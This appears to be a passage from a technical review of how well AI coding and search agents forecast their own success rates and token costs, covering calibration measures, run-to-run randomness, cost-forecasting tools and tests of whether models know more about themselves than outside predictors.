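Asking several models offers little protection against overoptimism, because they tend to make the same mistake. If a forecast above 50% counts as a prediction of success, the three models agreed on 87% of tasks before attempting them, but only 13% of those agreed predictions were right. Gemini predicted success almost every time, so nearly all the agreements must have been predictions of success.

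A bigger limitation is that developers have since replaced all the models tested, and success rates on the two benchmarks have risen sharply. According to jc-aiwiki, a wiki that draws on Anthropic's system card, Claude Fable 5 solves 95.5% of SWE-bench Verified and 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro. Repeating the experiments with such a model would almost certainly show less overconfidence, even if the model had no better information about its own chances.

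### Why overconfidence shrinks as success rates rise

Since no forecast can exceed 100%, overconfidence has an upper limit:

overconfidence ≤ 100% − success rate

An agent is most overconfident when it forecasts certain success on every task. That forecast is 73 points too high if the agent solves 27% of the tasks, and 4.5 points too high if it solves 95.5%. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex's mean forecast of 70% was 35 points too high. The same forecast would be 10 points too low for an agent that solved 80.3% of the tasks.

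The AUROC does not change automatically in this way, because it depends on how forecasts are distributed among the successes and among the failures, not on how many there are of each. Suppose a forecaster answers only 95% or 85%, and gives the higher number to 60% of the tasks the agent will complete and 40% of those it will fail. A randomly chosen success then gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), and the two tie 48% of the time. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60, whatever the success rate. The table follows this invented forecaster as the agent improves.

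| Success rate | Mean forecast | Overconfidence | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast at the success rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | +60 points | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 91% | +11 points | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| 95% | 91% | −4 points | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

Overconfidence disappears and the Brier score falls by a factor of eleven, even though the forecaster has learned nothing. A real agent's AUROC may rise or fall as it improves, because the tasks it still fails may be easier or harder to recognise, but it may also stay the same.

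The same arithmetic applies when one agent attempts different tasks. ActuIA, a trade publication, describes a 2026 preprint that tested GPT-4o, ChatGPT and o3 and linked their overconfidence to the difficulty of the questions, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. A forecaster that answers 80% to everything would also show this effect, because its forecasts would be 60 points too high on tasks with a 20% success rate and 10 points too low on tasks with a 90% success rate.

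### Forecasts from newer models

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) measured the forecasts that three newer open models made before taking any action. The models were GLM-5.2, with 744 billion parameters, and two models with 9 billion, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained for work in a computer terminal. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and TBLite, an easier set of 100 terminal tasks. Each model read only a task's instructions and estimated its chance of success five times, and the researchers averaged the five estimates. Each model then attempted every task 32 times.

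| Model and benchmark | Actual failure rate | Forecast failure rate | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, TBLite | 27% | 14% | 13 points |
| Tmax-9B, TBLite | 45% | 23% | 22 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B, TBLite | 58% | 20% | 38 points |
| GLM-5.2, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 38% | 23% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 69% | 45% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 78% | 37% | 41 points |

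Suvarna and colleagues conclude that small models are less well calibrated than the large one. This is true of Qwen3.5-9B by any measure. But Tmax-9B may look worse calibrated than GLM-5.2 largely because it had more failures. On TBLite, each of the two predicted about half as many failures as occurred. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Tmax-9B predicted a slightly larger share of its failures than GLM-5.2 did.

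GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 also predicted just under half of their failures before starting work. GLM-5.2 predicted only a slightly larger share of its failures, even though its overconfidence was much lower, at 13 to 15 points compared with their 35 and 37. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and the two earlier models could read the code.

The models did lower their forecasts on the harder benchmark. Each model's average forecast fell by more than half as much as its success rate. For Tmax-9B, the forecast fell by about 22 points and the success rate by 24.

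Results on individual tasks were mixed. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success on a task that involves authentication over a web connection. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On another task, GLM-5.2 forecast 96% and solved it 29 times, while Qwen3.5-9B forecast 18% and solved it once. On the second task, at least, the small model's forecast reflected its own weakness.

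Suvarna and colleagues don't report an AUROC, but their Brier scores allow a rough check on how much the forecasts tell apart. A Brier score is a mean squared error, so it splits into two parts:

Brier score = overconfidence² + remainder

The remainder is the score a model would have got if it had lowered every forecast by its average overconfidence. If the forecasts carry useful information about individual tasks, the remainder should be clearly lower than the score from forecasting the model's success rate for every task. The table shows this comparison for the pre-task forecasts that Kaddour and colleagues collected on SWE-bench Pro and for the TBLite forecasts.

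| Model | Brier score | Remainder | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Tmax-9B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

Only GPT-5.2-Codex does noticeably better than the constant forecast, by about 0.02. Differences of 0.01 mean little because the published figures are rounded. With their average optimism removed, the forecasts are little better as probabilities than the model's overall success rate. They may still rank tasks to some extent (Claude's AUROC is 0.64, for example), since forecasts that are too spread out lose points even when their order is good.

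### Ratings of finished work

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked several newer agents to rate their work after finishing it. Each task was to rebuild a program from a compiled copy and its documentation, and the score was the percentage of hidden tests that the new program passed. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored 65% and 61% on average and overrated themselves by about 20 points. GPT-5.6 Sol, which averaged 82%, also overrated itself, and rated some runs above 90% that had scored below 50%.

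Claude Opus 5, by contrast, averaged 96.8% and usually underrated itself by more than 10 points. It rated itself 86% on two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. Its ratings were about as high as Opus 4.8's, which must also have averaged about 85%, so the change came from its average score, which was more than 30 points higher. The wording and timing of the question also changed, so the comparison isn't exact. On the source code of PHP, a very large program, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both rated themselves at around 70% but scored 7% and 14.5%.

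Forecasts of running time went wrong in a similar way. Before starting, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both predicted about an hour and a half for most tasks. Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average, so its forecasts looked well calibrated. GPT-5.5 averaged 17.5 minutes, and its forecasts were typically about four times too long. Neither model's forecasts varied much with how long the task actually took. In a later test with Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, access to the documentation and a working environment did not consistently make the forecasts more accurate.

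### Whether more capable models forecast better

Larger models seem less overconfident, up to a point. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) compared agents' predictions of their own scores with their actual scores. The smallest model was the most overconfident, while the medium and large models were about as overconfident as each other. Greater reasoning effort had almost no effect, as Barkan and colleagues also found. Giving agents more information about the task reduced the error, and details of the protocol helped most.

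In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict how often they would behave in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were not detectably more accurate than much smaller models. These predictions mostly concern conduct, so they are only indirect evidence about how well agents forecast their success on tasks.

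The calibration of stated confidence in answers to questions has improved in at least one case that higher accuracy can't explain. On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 answered 74.5% of questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.6 answered 76.0%, but the expected calibration error fell from 0.141 to 0.069 and the Brier score improved from 0.149 to 0.103. Between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, however, the calibration error got slightly worse even though accuracy rose by 7 points.

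Overconfidence also varies between developers' models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), agents researched questions and then stated their confidence in their answers. GPT-5.6 Sol was about 98% confident on average and right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried among other material.

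Overconfident agents can sometimes still be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) had eight models judge their own progress while controlling agents in a physical or simulated space. Their confidence was generally too high, but its AUROC for telling correct judgements from incorrect ones ranged from 0.53 to 0.93, depending on the model and the kind of judgement. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* also treats agents' stated confidence as useful for ranking, but as needing recalibration before it can be read as a probability. Judging progress is easier than forecasting success, because an agent can observe what it has already done.

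## The case that outcome and cost are settled during the run

Forecasts made before a run may be poor partly because the events that decide the attempt have not happened yet. Bjarnason and colleagues describe a Django task in which a model had to make it easier to loop over a class that splits lists into pages. Two runs at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, examined the code more carefully and succeeded.

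A single pair of runs can't prove that the choice of words caused the failure, because the runs also differed in many later choices. But no forecast made beforehand could have distinguished them, since the model, instructions and code were identical. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, found that results varied most from run to run on complex tasks spanning several applications, and least on simple tasks in one application. Its explanation is that runs with more decisions have more chances to diverge early, and the differences then compound. If that is right, chance will matter more as people give agents longer tasks.

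### How chance limits a perfect forecaster

Suppose an agent completes task A 80% of the time and task B 40% of the time, and a forecaster knows both figures exactly. Ten attempts at each task would typically give these results:

| Task | Forecast | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 0.4 | 4 | 6 |

The 12 successes and 8 failures form 96 success-failure pairs. The forecaster correctly ranks the 48 pairs with a success on A and a failure on B, and wrongly ranks the 8 with a success on B and a failure on A. The other 40 pairs are ties because both attempts are at the same task. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (48 + 20) / 96 = 0.71. No forecaster could improve on this without information from the runs themselves.

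For two tasks attempted equally often, with chances of success a and b (a being the higher), the best possible score is:

AUROC = ½ + (a − b) / (2 × (a + b) × (2 − a − b))

This value equals 1 only if the agent always completes one task and never completes the other. If its chances of completing them are 60% and 50%, the value is only 0.55, because the tasks are almost equally hard for the agent.

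The Brier score has a similar limit. In the example, perfect forecasts have an expected score of 0.20, while a constant forecast of 60% scores 0.24. The possible improvement depends on how much of the variation in results lies between tasks and how much lies between attempts at the same task. Statisticians call the between-task share the intraclass correlation, and for results that are simply pass or fail it has a convenient interpretation:

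intraclass correlation = P(success, given that another attempt at the task succeeded) − P(success, given that another attempt failed)

In the example, this is 67% − 50%, or about 0.17. The Brier score of perfect forecasts is lower than that of the constant forecast by the same proportion (0.20 compared with 0.24).

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured the share of variance in success that comes from differences in task difficulty. Across models, it ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, which sets general assistant tasks, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests whether a model can find and combine facts from several documents. At 0.30, perfect knowledge of every task's difficulty would reduce the Brier score by only 30%.

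Results for an early coding agent fall in the same range. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of the agent of that name, using GPT-4, on the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. The published figures imply that the agent had a 67% chance of solving a task it had solved in another run, compared with 7% for a task it had failed. The difference gives an intraclass correlation of 0.60.

Chance therefore limits self-forecasts, but it probably does not explain most of their weakness. The tau2-bench results from Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues suggest a limit between 0.86 and 0.95, and the agent that Al-Haque and Johnson studied either always succeeded or always failed on 82% of its tasks. The self-forecasts that Kaddour and colleagues collected scored only 0.53 to 0.64. The gap is large, though the comparison is loose because those forecasts were for different agents and harder tasks.

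### Confidence during long searches

Once a run has started, some of the chance events have already happened, so a forecaster that follows the run should be able to predict better than one that forecasts beforehand. Li and colleagues tested this with five open models with 27 billion to a trillion parameters. The agents could search the web and read pages, with a limit of 80 tool calls. They attempted each of 646 questions eight times and stated a confidence between 0 and 100 with every tool call.

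The questions came from three benchmarks. BrowseComp contains questions about facts that take persistent searching to find, BrowseComp-zh is its Chinese counterpart, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) contains expert questions in many subjects. The average run took 32 steps on BrowseComp, 21 on BrowseComp-zh and 14 on HLE. The researchers divided each run of at least 11 steps into equal stages and measured how well the confidence stated at each stage distinguished runs that later succeeded from those that failed. The table shows each model's AUROC, averaged over the three benchmarks.

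| Model | Success rate | 20% of the way | 50% | 70% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41% | 0.533 | 0.583 | 0.532 | 0.855 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 39% | 0.561 | 0.585 | 0.593 | 0.851 |
| GLM-4.7 | 38% | 0.576 | 0.594 | 0.625 | 0.852 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50% | 0.564 | 0.561 | 0.567 | 0.876 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62% | 0.645 | 0.671 | 0.647 | 0.820 |

Averaged over all models and benchmarks, the AUROC of stated confidence was at most 0.60 halfway through the run, still below 0.70 after 90% of it, and 0.85 at the end. Signals based on token probabilities did worse throughout. Using the lowest confidence so far instead of the latest raised the halfway AUROC only to 0.62, and classifiers that combined five signals never beat stated confidence alone.

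The wording of the main prompt could have produced part of this pattern, because it asked how likely the next action was to find relevant information, not how likely the final answer was to be right. Li and colleagues therefore tested Qwen3.5-122B on the two BrowseComp benchmarks with two other prompts that did ask about the final answer. Confidence was still uninformative until near the end, so the wording is probably not the main cause.

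An agent's stated confidence can be a weak predictor even when the record of its run already contains some information about the outcome. In a further experiment on BrowseComp, a second model, GLM-5.1, read GLM-4.7's record up to each stage and looked for signs of trouble such as repeated failed searches. Its AUROC was 0.622 after a tenth of the run and 0.680 at halfway, compared with 0.555 and 0.560 for GLM-4.7's stated confidence. By the end of the run, GLM-4.7's confidence was the better predictor, at 0.933 compared with 0.806.

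### Changes of direction

Li and colleagues attribute the late jump to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. For one question, the agent had to identify a headmaster of the 1940s to 1960s who taught a future Nobel laureate and became an ambassador in the 1970s. It first looked for headmasters who became ambassadors, with confidence of 70% and then 65%. It then switched to looking for a headmaster whose student won a Nobel Prize (60%), and then combined the clues (55%), which led it to the correct answer, Francis L. Bartels. Its confidence rose to 95% as it confirmed the details. Confidence was lowest just before the breakthrough, and the earlier figures applied to searches that the agent soon gave up.

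To count such switches, the researchers searched the records for 24 patterns of wording, such as "let me try a different approach". They checked the method by hand on 200 runs. Almost every switch it detected was real, but it missed about a quarter of them, so the true numbers are higher than these:

| Benchmark | Average switches per run | Runs with a detected switch |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 8.5 | 86.8% |
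| BrowseComp-zh | 4.7 | 69.7% |
| HLE | 1.3 | 36.9% |

Confidence became more informative after the last switch, as expected if switching breaks the link between confidence and outcome. In the five steps before the last switch, the rank correlation between confidence and correctness stayed below 0.15 for every model and benchmark. Five steps after the switch, it had risen to between 0.3 and 0.5.

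Hard questions could explain both the frequent switching and the poor signals, so Li and colleagues repeated the comparison for GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp within groups of questions of similar difficulty. Between the step before the last switch and the fifth step after it, AUROC rose from 0.490 to 0.742 on hard questions, from 0.539 to 0.821 on medium ones and from 0.567 to 0.766 on easy ones.

This is reasonable evidence that switching matters, but steps after the last switch come later in the run, when confidence becomes more informative anyway. No one can tell which switch is the last until the run is over, and an agent often stops switching because it has found the answer.

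How often models switch can't be the whole explanation either. Three of the models also attempted Terminal-Bench 2.0, where their confidence halfway through a task had an AUROC of 0.655 to 0.781. They switched in half of those runs, compared with 86.8% on BrowseComp. Li and colleagues suggest that terminal commands change files and so commit the agent to its early choices, while an abandoned web search has no lasting effect. But switching was even rarer on HLE than on Terminal-Bench, and they report weak early signals there too. Terminal-Bench tasks may also differ so much in difficulty that a model can partly rank them from the instructions. The AUROC on those tasks was already between 0.66 and 0.76 a fifth of the way through.

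### Restarting or intervening midway

An agent's developer can use stated confidence to correct a run while it is happening or to decide whether to repeat it afterwards. Li and colleagues report how reliably low confidence identified failures at both points. If 62 of every 100 runs fail, as they did on average in this study, their figures imply roughly the following numbers:

| Rule | Failures it flags | Successes it flags by mistake |
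|---|---|---|
| Halfway, confidence below 80% | 38 of 62 | 18 of 38 |
| Halfway, confidence below 90% | 60 of 62 | 33 of 38 |
| At the end, confidence below 80% | 29 of 62 | 2 of 38 |
| At the end, confidence below 90% | 47 of 62 | 6 of 38 |

The stricter threshold flags nearly every run when applied halfway through, so it is hardly better than intervening at random. When applied at the end, it catches three quarters of the failures and wrongly flags only about one success in six.

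The researchers then compared two existing methods. AUQ checks the agent's confidence at each step, and if it falls below 80%, the agent reflects and makes a new plan within the same run. BrowseConf-Neg checks the agent's confidence in its final answer. If that is below 90%, the agent starts again from scratch, with a warning that its previous answer was probably wrong. It can make up to ten attempts in total. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave more accurate answers with both models and on all three benchmarks, and accuracy kept rising with each further attempt.

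The two methods differ in what they do as well as when they do it, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of timing. A fresh start may help because it discards a misleading history, and a method that stopped weak runs halfway and restarted them might do better than AUQ. Combinatorial solvers also gain from restarts, but they need only a time limit, not a forecast. BrowseConf-Neg saves no compute on failed attempts because it runs each one to the end, but it can identify most of them.

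### Why a finished patch may be harder to judge

The final AUROC of 0.85 is very different from the coding results of Kaddour and colleagues, whose reviewers ranked finished patches no better than forecasters had ranked the tasks beforehand. One possible reason is that finished answers to research questions are easier to check than patches. An agent that suspects Francis L. Bartels is the answer can look up whether he was a headmaster, whom he taught and when he became an ambassador. If everything matches, the answer is almost certainly right. The coding reviewers couldn't see the tests a patch had to pass, and they could only read the code, not run it.

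The differences between benchmarks in Li and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Averaged over the five models, the AUROC of final confidence was 0.89 on BrowseComp and 0.85 on BrowseComp-zh, but 0.79 on HLE, where an agent often can't confirm difficult mathematics or science by looking up clues. On Terminal-Bench it was between 0.79 and 0.87. Agents there could run commands and see the output, so working with code does not in itself prevent an agent from judging its result well.

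But the studies differ in other ways that could matter as much. Li and colleagues asked the working agent about its own run, while Kaddour and colleagues used a separate reviewer. The sample was also only 100 patches, so the true AUROC for GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews could be as high as 0.70. Barkan and colleagues also asked the working agent and saw a clear improvement by the end of the run in only four of ten models, so asking the working agent is not enough by itself. A direct test would have the same model review the same patches with and without permission to run code.

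### How much cost varies between runs

Solver researchers mostly forecast running time, and the closest counterpart for an agent is the number of tokens it uses. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each SWE-bench Verified task, using the OpenHands scaffold. A task took about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-step question about code and 1,200 times as many as a typical conversation about code.

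Most of these are input tokens, because the scaffold sends the whole conversation so far to the model with every call. Suppose the first call has 5,000 input tokens and each later call adds 2,000 more. Twenty calls then use 480,000 input tokens in total, and forty use 1.76 million, nearly four times as many, so a modest number of extra calls can add a lot to the bill. Providers charge much less for text that the model has recently processed, but in Bai and colleagues' analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5, this repeated text was still the largest part of the bill at every stage.

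Bai and colleagues report in their abstract that runs of one task can differ by up to 30 times in total tokens. On average, though, the most expensive of a model's four runs on a task used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest. The two figures are compatible because one extreme case among 4,000 combinations of model and task would set the maximum but barely affect the average.

The average twofold gap is a better guide to an ordinary run than the thirtyfold gap. If token use is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, a twofold gap between the highest and lowest of four runs corresponds to a standard deviation of about a factor of 1.4. About two thirds of runs would then use between 70% and 140% of the tokens of a typical run on the same task. A thirtyfold gap would be practically impossible under that distribution, so either token use must vary far more on some tasks than on others, or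 runs must occasionally go wrong and use far more tokens than usual, much as solvers with heavy-tailed running times occasionally take far longer. Bai and colleagues did find that the tasks that use the most tokens also vary the most between runs.

Some of the variation arises within single calls to a model. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites Chen and coauthors' finding that the cost of repeating an identical query varies substantially, and links this to the hidden reasoning models produce before answering. In about a third of 336 comparisons, the model with the lower listed price cost more to use.

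How long a task takes a person is only a rough guide to an agent's token use. SWE-bench Verified includes experts' estimates of the time a developer would need, which Bai and colleagues grouped as under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, and over an hour. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, was 0.32 between these ratings and token use. About 7% of the tasks in the shortest group used more tokens than the average task in the longest group. Three groups are too few to distinguish between most tasks, which may partly explain the weak correlation.

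Higher spending doesn't indicate success either. When the researchers ranked each model's four runs on a task by cost, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then stopped improving. In the more expensive runs, the models went back to view and edit the same files far more often. Failed tasks also tended to cost more than solved ones. Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more tokens on the 100 tasks that every model failed than on the 230 that every model solved, while the difference for GPT-5 was under half a million. A buyer therefore tends to pay most for failed tasks, so a reliable warning of failure would save more than the average cost of a run.

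### Agents' forecasts of their own cost

Bai and colleagues also asked each model to forecast its token use before starting. The agent could explore the code and run the existing tests but not attempt a fix. It then estimated the input and output tokens for each stage, with one worked example provided.

The highest correlation between forecast and actual token use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. For input tokens, the highest was 0.38, for Kimi-K2. Even after the best linear rescaling, forecasts with a correlation of 0.39 would account for only about 15% of the variation in token use. Every model's forecasts were also too low, especially for input tokens.

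Removing the worked example made the underestimates worse, even though the example might have anchored the models to a low number. Removing it also reduced the correlations to between 0.12 and 0.21 for the two models that still followed the instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

Chance variation between runs can explain only a small part of these low correlations. Bai and colleagues average their token counts over the four runs of each task, which removes much of that variation, and a typical run was not far from its task's average. The larger problem is that the models did not predict which tasks would take them the most tokens, and rescaling can't correct that.

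Forecasting sometimes cost more than doing the task. GPT-5.2's forecasts cost less than 6% as much as the task and Claude Sonnet 4.5's cost 32% as much, but forecasts from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 cost more than twice as much. Neither of those two models produced the best forecasts.

### Cost forecasts that follow the run

A cost forecast can improve during the run because part of the cost is already known and each call provides more information about what remains. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) built a statistical forecaster on this principle. They trained and tested it on 11,712 runs by six models on 240 tasks covering software repair, web-style search, exam questions and long documents. No task appeared in both the training and test data.

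TokenCast treats a run as a series of segments and predicts three quantities for each: the number of model calls, the growth in the length of the input, and the remaining cost. It tracks input growth separately because later calls have to process the added text again:

extra cost of later calls = tokens added × number of calls still to come

If an agent opens a 10,000-token file with 20 calls left, it adds 200,000 tokens to the run's total, because each remaining call includes the file in its input. TokenCast updates its forecast after every call, using the record of the run. These updates take a total of about 33 milliseconds per run and require no extra language model calls.

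The table shows how much TokenCast and the agents' own forecasts reduced average error on SWE-bench Verified, compared with always guessing the median from past runs. The "during the run" figures are for forecasts of the tokens still to be used after each call.

| Model | Before: TokenCast | Before: self-forecast | During: TokenCast | During: self-forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 20% | 15% | 38% | 3% |
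| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12% | 19% | 33% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 15% | 54% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8% | 16% | 40% | 11% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 32% | 22% | 37% | 13% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10% | 12% | 30% | 2% |

Before the run, neither TokenCast nor the agents' forecasts are consistently better than the other, and neither is much better than guessing the median. During the run, TokenCast's advantage over the median roughly doubles, while the agents' forecasts become barely better than the median. The median guess ignores how far the run has progressed, so part of TokenCast's gain may come just from counting the calls so far.

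Ouyang and colleagues found the same contrast when they compared TokenCast with the best of four rival methods for each combination of benchmark and model. TokenCast's average error was 2.2% higher than the best rival's for predictions made before the run and 27.8% lower for predictions made during it.

TokenCast also gives a range that should contain the actual token use 90% of the time. In tests on repeated runs by GPT-5.4, the range given before the run contained the actual token use 82% of the time and was 752,500 tokens wide on average. During the run, the range was about half as wide and contained the remaining token use 91% of the time. The agents' own 90% ranges, which were not calibrated on past results, were right 53% of the time before the run and 77% during it.

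The forecasts had to change because of events during individual runs. In one software repair, the expected total rose after a check failed, then fell when the agent found a workaround that passed. In a question about a long document, the forecast rose when the agent kept working with files after writing its answer. A forecaster could hardly have predicted either event from the task description.

Success is harder to track during a run than cost. Every call adds a known amount to the bill, so the amount spent by the halfway point is a minimum for the total. A search that has found nothing after 20 steps has no equivalent partial result, and it may still find the answer on the 21st.

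### Averages are easier to predict

The main reply to this view is that chance matters much less over many attempts. *SWE-agent* reports six runs that each solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of the tasks, though which tasks they solved varied considerably. Bjarnason and colleagues also found that, on 500 tasks, an agent's overall success rate had a standard deviation of at most 1.8 percentage points between runs.

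In the two-task example, an agent that attempts 100 tasks like A and 100 like B should complete 120 on average. The standard deviation is √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 100 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 6.3, so the total will fall between about 108 and 132 in 95% of cases. The forecaster can't tell which tasks will fail but can predict how many will fail quite closely. Total cost is also easier to predict than the cost of a single run. If individual runs differ from an accurate forecast by about 35%, the total for 100 similar tasks will differ by about 3.5%.

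This works only when the errors are independent. If an agent forecasts half the true cost of every task, its forecast for the total will also be half the true figure. The same applies to overconfidence and to misjudging a whole new project. Averaging removes chance errors, so any error that remains in a large total comes from the forecaster.

Someone with a single important task can also improve their chances by paying for several attempts. In Bjarnason and colleagues' own scaffold, Devstral-2 solved an average of 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified tasks per attempt, and 76.2% at least once in five attempts. The user then has to recognise the successful attempt, which is easy when the answer is a name like Francis L. Bartels and much harder when it is a patch judged by hidden tests.

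## Whether an agent knows more about its chances than an outside observer

A success forecast can come from the agent's own model or from a separate predictor. The choice depends largely on whether the model has privileged access, meaning information about its own abilities that it can use but an outsider can't get from the task and the record of past results. An agent with privileged access should forecast its own success better than an equally capable outsider with the same task description and record. If agents lack it, a company could instead use one small, cheap predictor for all of them.

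An agent that forecasts its own success well does not necessarily know more about its chances than an outside observer. Hathidara measured the confidence that an untrained agent with 7 billion parameters stated in its first three steps in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents do chores through text commands. This confidence had a between-task AUROC of about 0.83. But some chores may be harder for every agent, and an observer that knew which chores agents usually fail might have scored just as well.

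### A fair test

A fair test gives the agent and the outsider the same information and the same training data, and changes only which model makes the prediction. It should also run in both directions, because one model may simply be the better forecaster. Let S(A→B) be model A's score at predicting model B. Then:

self-advantage = ½ × [S(A→A) + S(B→B)] − ½ × [S(A→B) + S(B→A)]

If A is the better forecaster, its scores for predicting itself, S(A→A), and for predicting B, S(A→B), both rise, so its advantage cancels out of the comparison. If B is easier to predict, both agents' scores for predicting B, S(B→B) and S(A→B), rise, so that effect cancels out too.

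If a model predicts itself better than it predicts another model, that doesn't prove it observes its own workings. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) warns that differences in training could also explain the advantage. For someone who only needs a forecast, the explanation matters less than whether the advantage is real and large enough to use.

### Evidence that models can predict their own behaviour

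Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) found the best-known evidence for privileged access in *Looking Inward*. They asked models about their answers to hypothetical prompts, such as what the second character of their completion of a given sentence would be. They fine-tuned one model on such questions about its own behaviour and another on the same number of questions about the first model's behaviour. Both then predicted the first model's answers to new kinds of prompt, without writing out any reasoning first.

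Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. On average, each model was about 15 percentage points more accurate about itself than the other model was about it. More training data would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

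A second experiment changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about how GPT-4o would behave afterwards. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it was not just repeating what it had learned about how it used to behave.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may work out its answer internally and then report the property it was asked about. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of long outputs. When asked about the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the length of their response, they did no better than always guessing the most common result. They also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up question would sway them. Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o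 predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time.

Both limits give reason to doubt that agents can forecast their own success, because an agent's run is a very long output and its success depends on whether the work is correct as well as on what the agent does. Binder and colleagues point out that even a model that can anticipate its own answer has no direct access to the truth about the question.

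### Predicting whether an answer will be correct

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) applied the fair test by fine-tuning models to predict, from the question alone, whether a particular model would answer it correctly. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. Each predictor learned from about 10,000 results and was tested on about 3,500 other questions. The table gives the AUROC for two large models.

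| Predictor | Predicting Qwen2.5-72B | Predicting Llama3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.753 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.747 |

The self-advantage is only about 0.01, and two pairs of smaller models give 0.009 and 0.005. Differences this small could easily be noise, since two separate experiments that trained Qwen2.5-7B to predict itself produced AUROCs of 0.719 and 0.730, a gap of 0.011.

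Other models' results were more useful for prediction than self-knowledge. Xiao and colleagues trained one Qwen3-8B model on the records of eight models. Its predictions from the question alone were about 2 percentage points more accurate than those of predictors trained on a single model's record. The combined predictor had eight times as many results to learn from, and other models' results help because models tend to fail on the same questions. Ge and colleagues found that coding agents also tend to fail on the same tasks.

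The outside model's ability mattered more when it could also read the finished answer. Qwen2.5-72B then judged Llama3-70B's answers with an AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.788 when Llama judged its own. A stronger outside model may therefore review finished work better than the model that produced it.

Models tend to get the same questions right and wrong, which could also hide a small advantage in predicting their own success. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used activation probes to predict whether each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters would answer a question correctly. The probes used either the model's own activations or those of another model reading the same question. On the full test sets, the other models' activations generally predicted success about as well. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions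 and 75% of maths questions, so signs that one would fail usually applied to the other too.

Ashuach and colleagues therefore scored the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations now predicted its success better than the other model's did. When they added a fourth model, with 32 billion parameters, this advantage averaged about 0.02 AUROC. There was no advantage on maths questions. They suggest that success at recalling facts depends on what a particular model has memorised, whereas the difficulty of a maths problem depends on its structure, which any model can detect.

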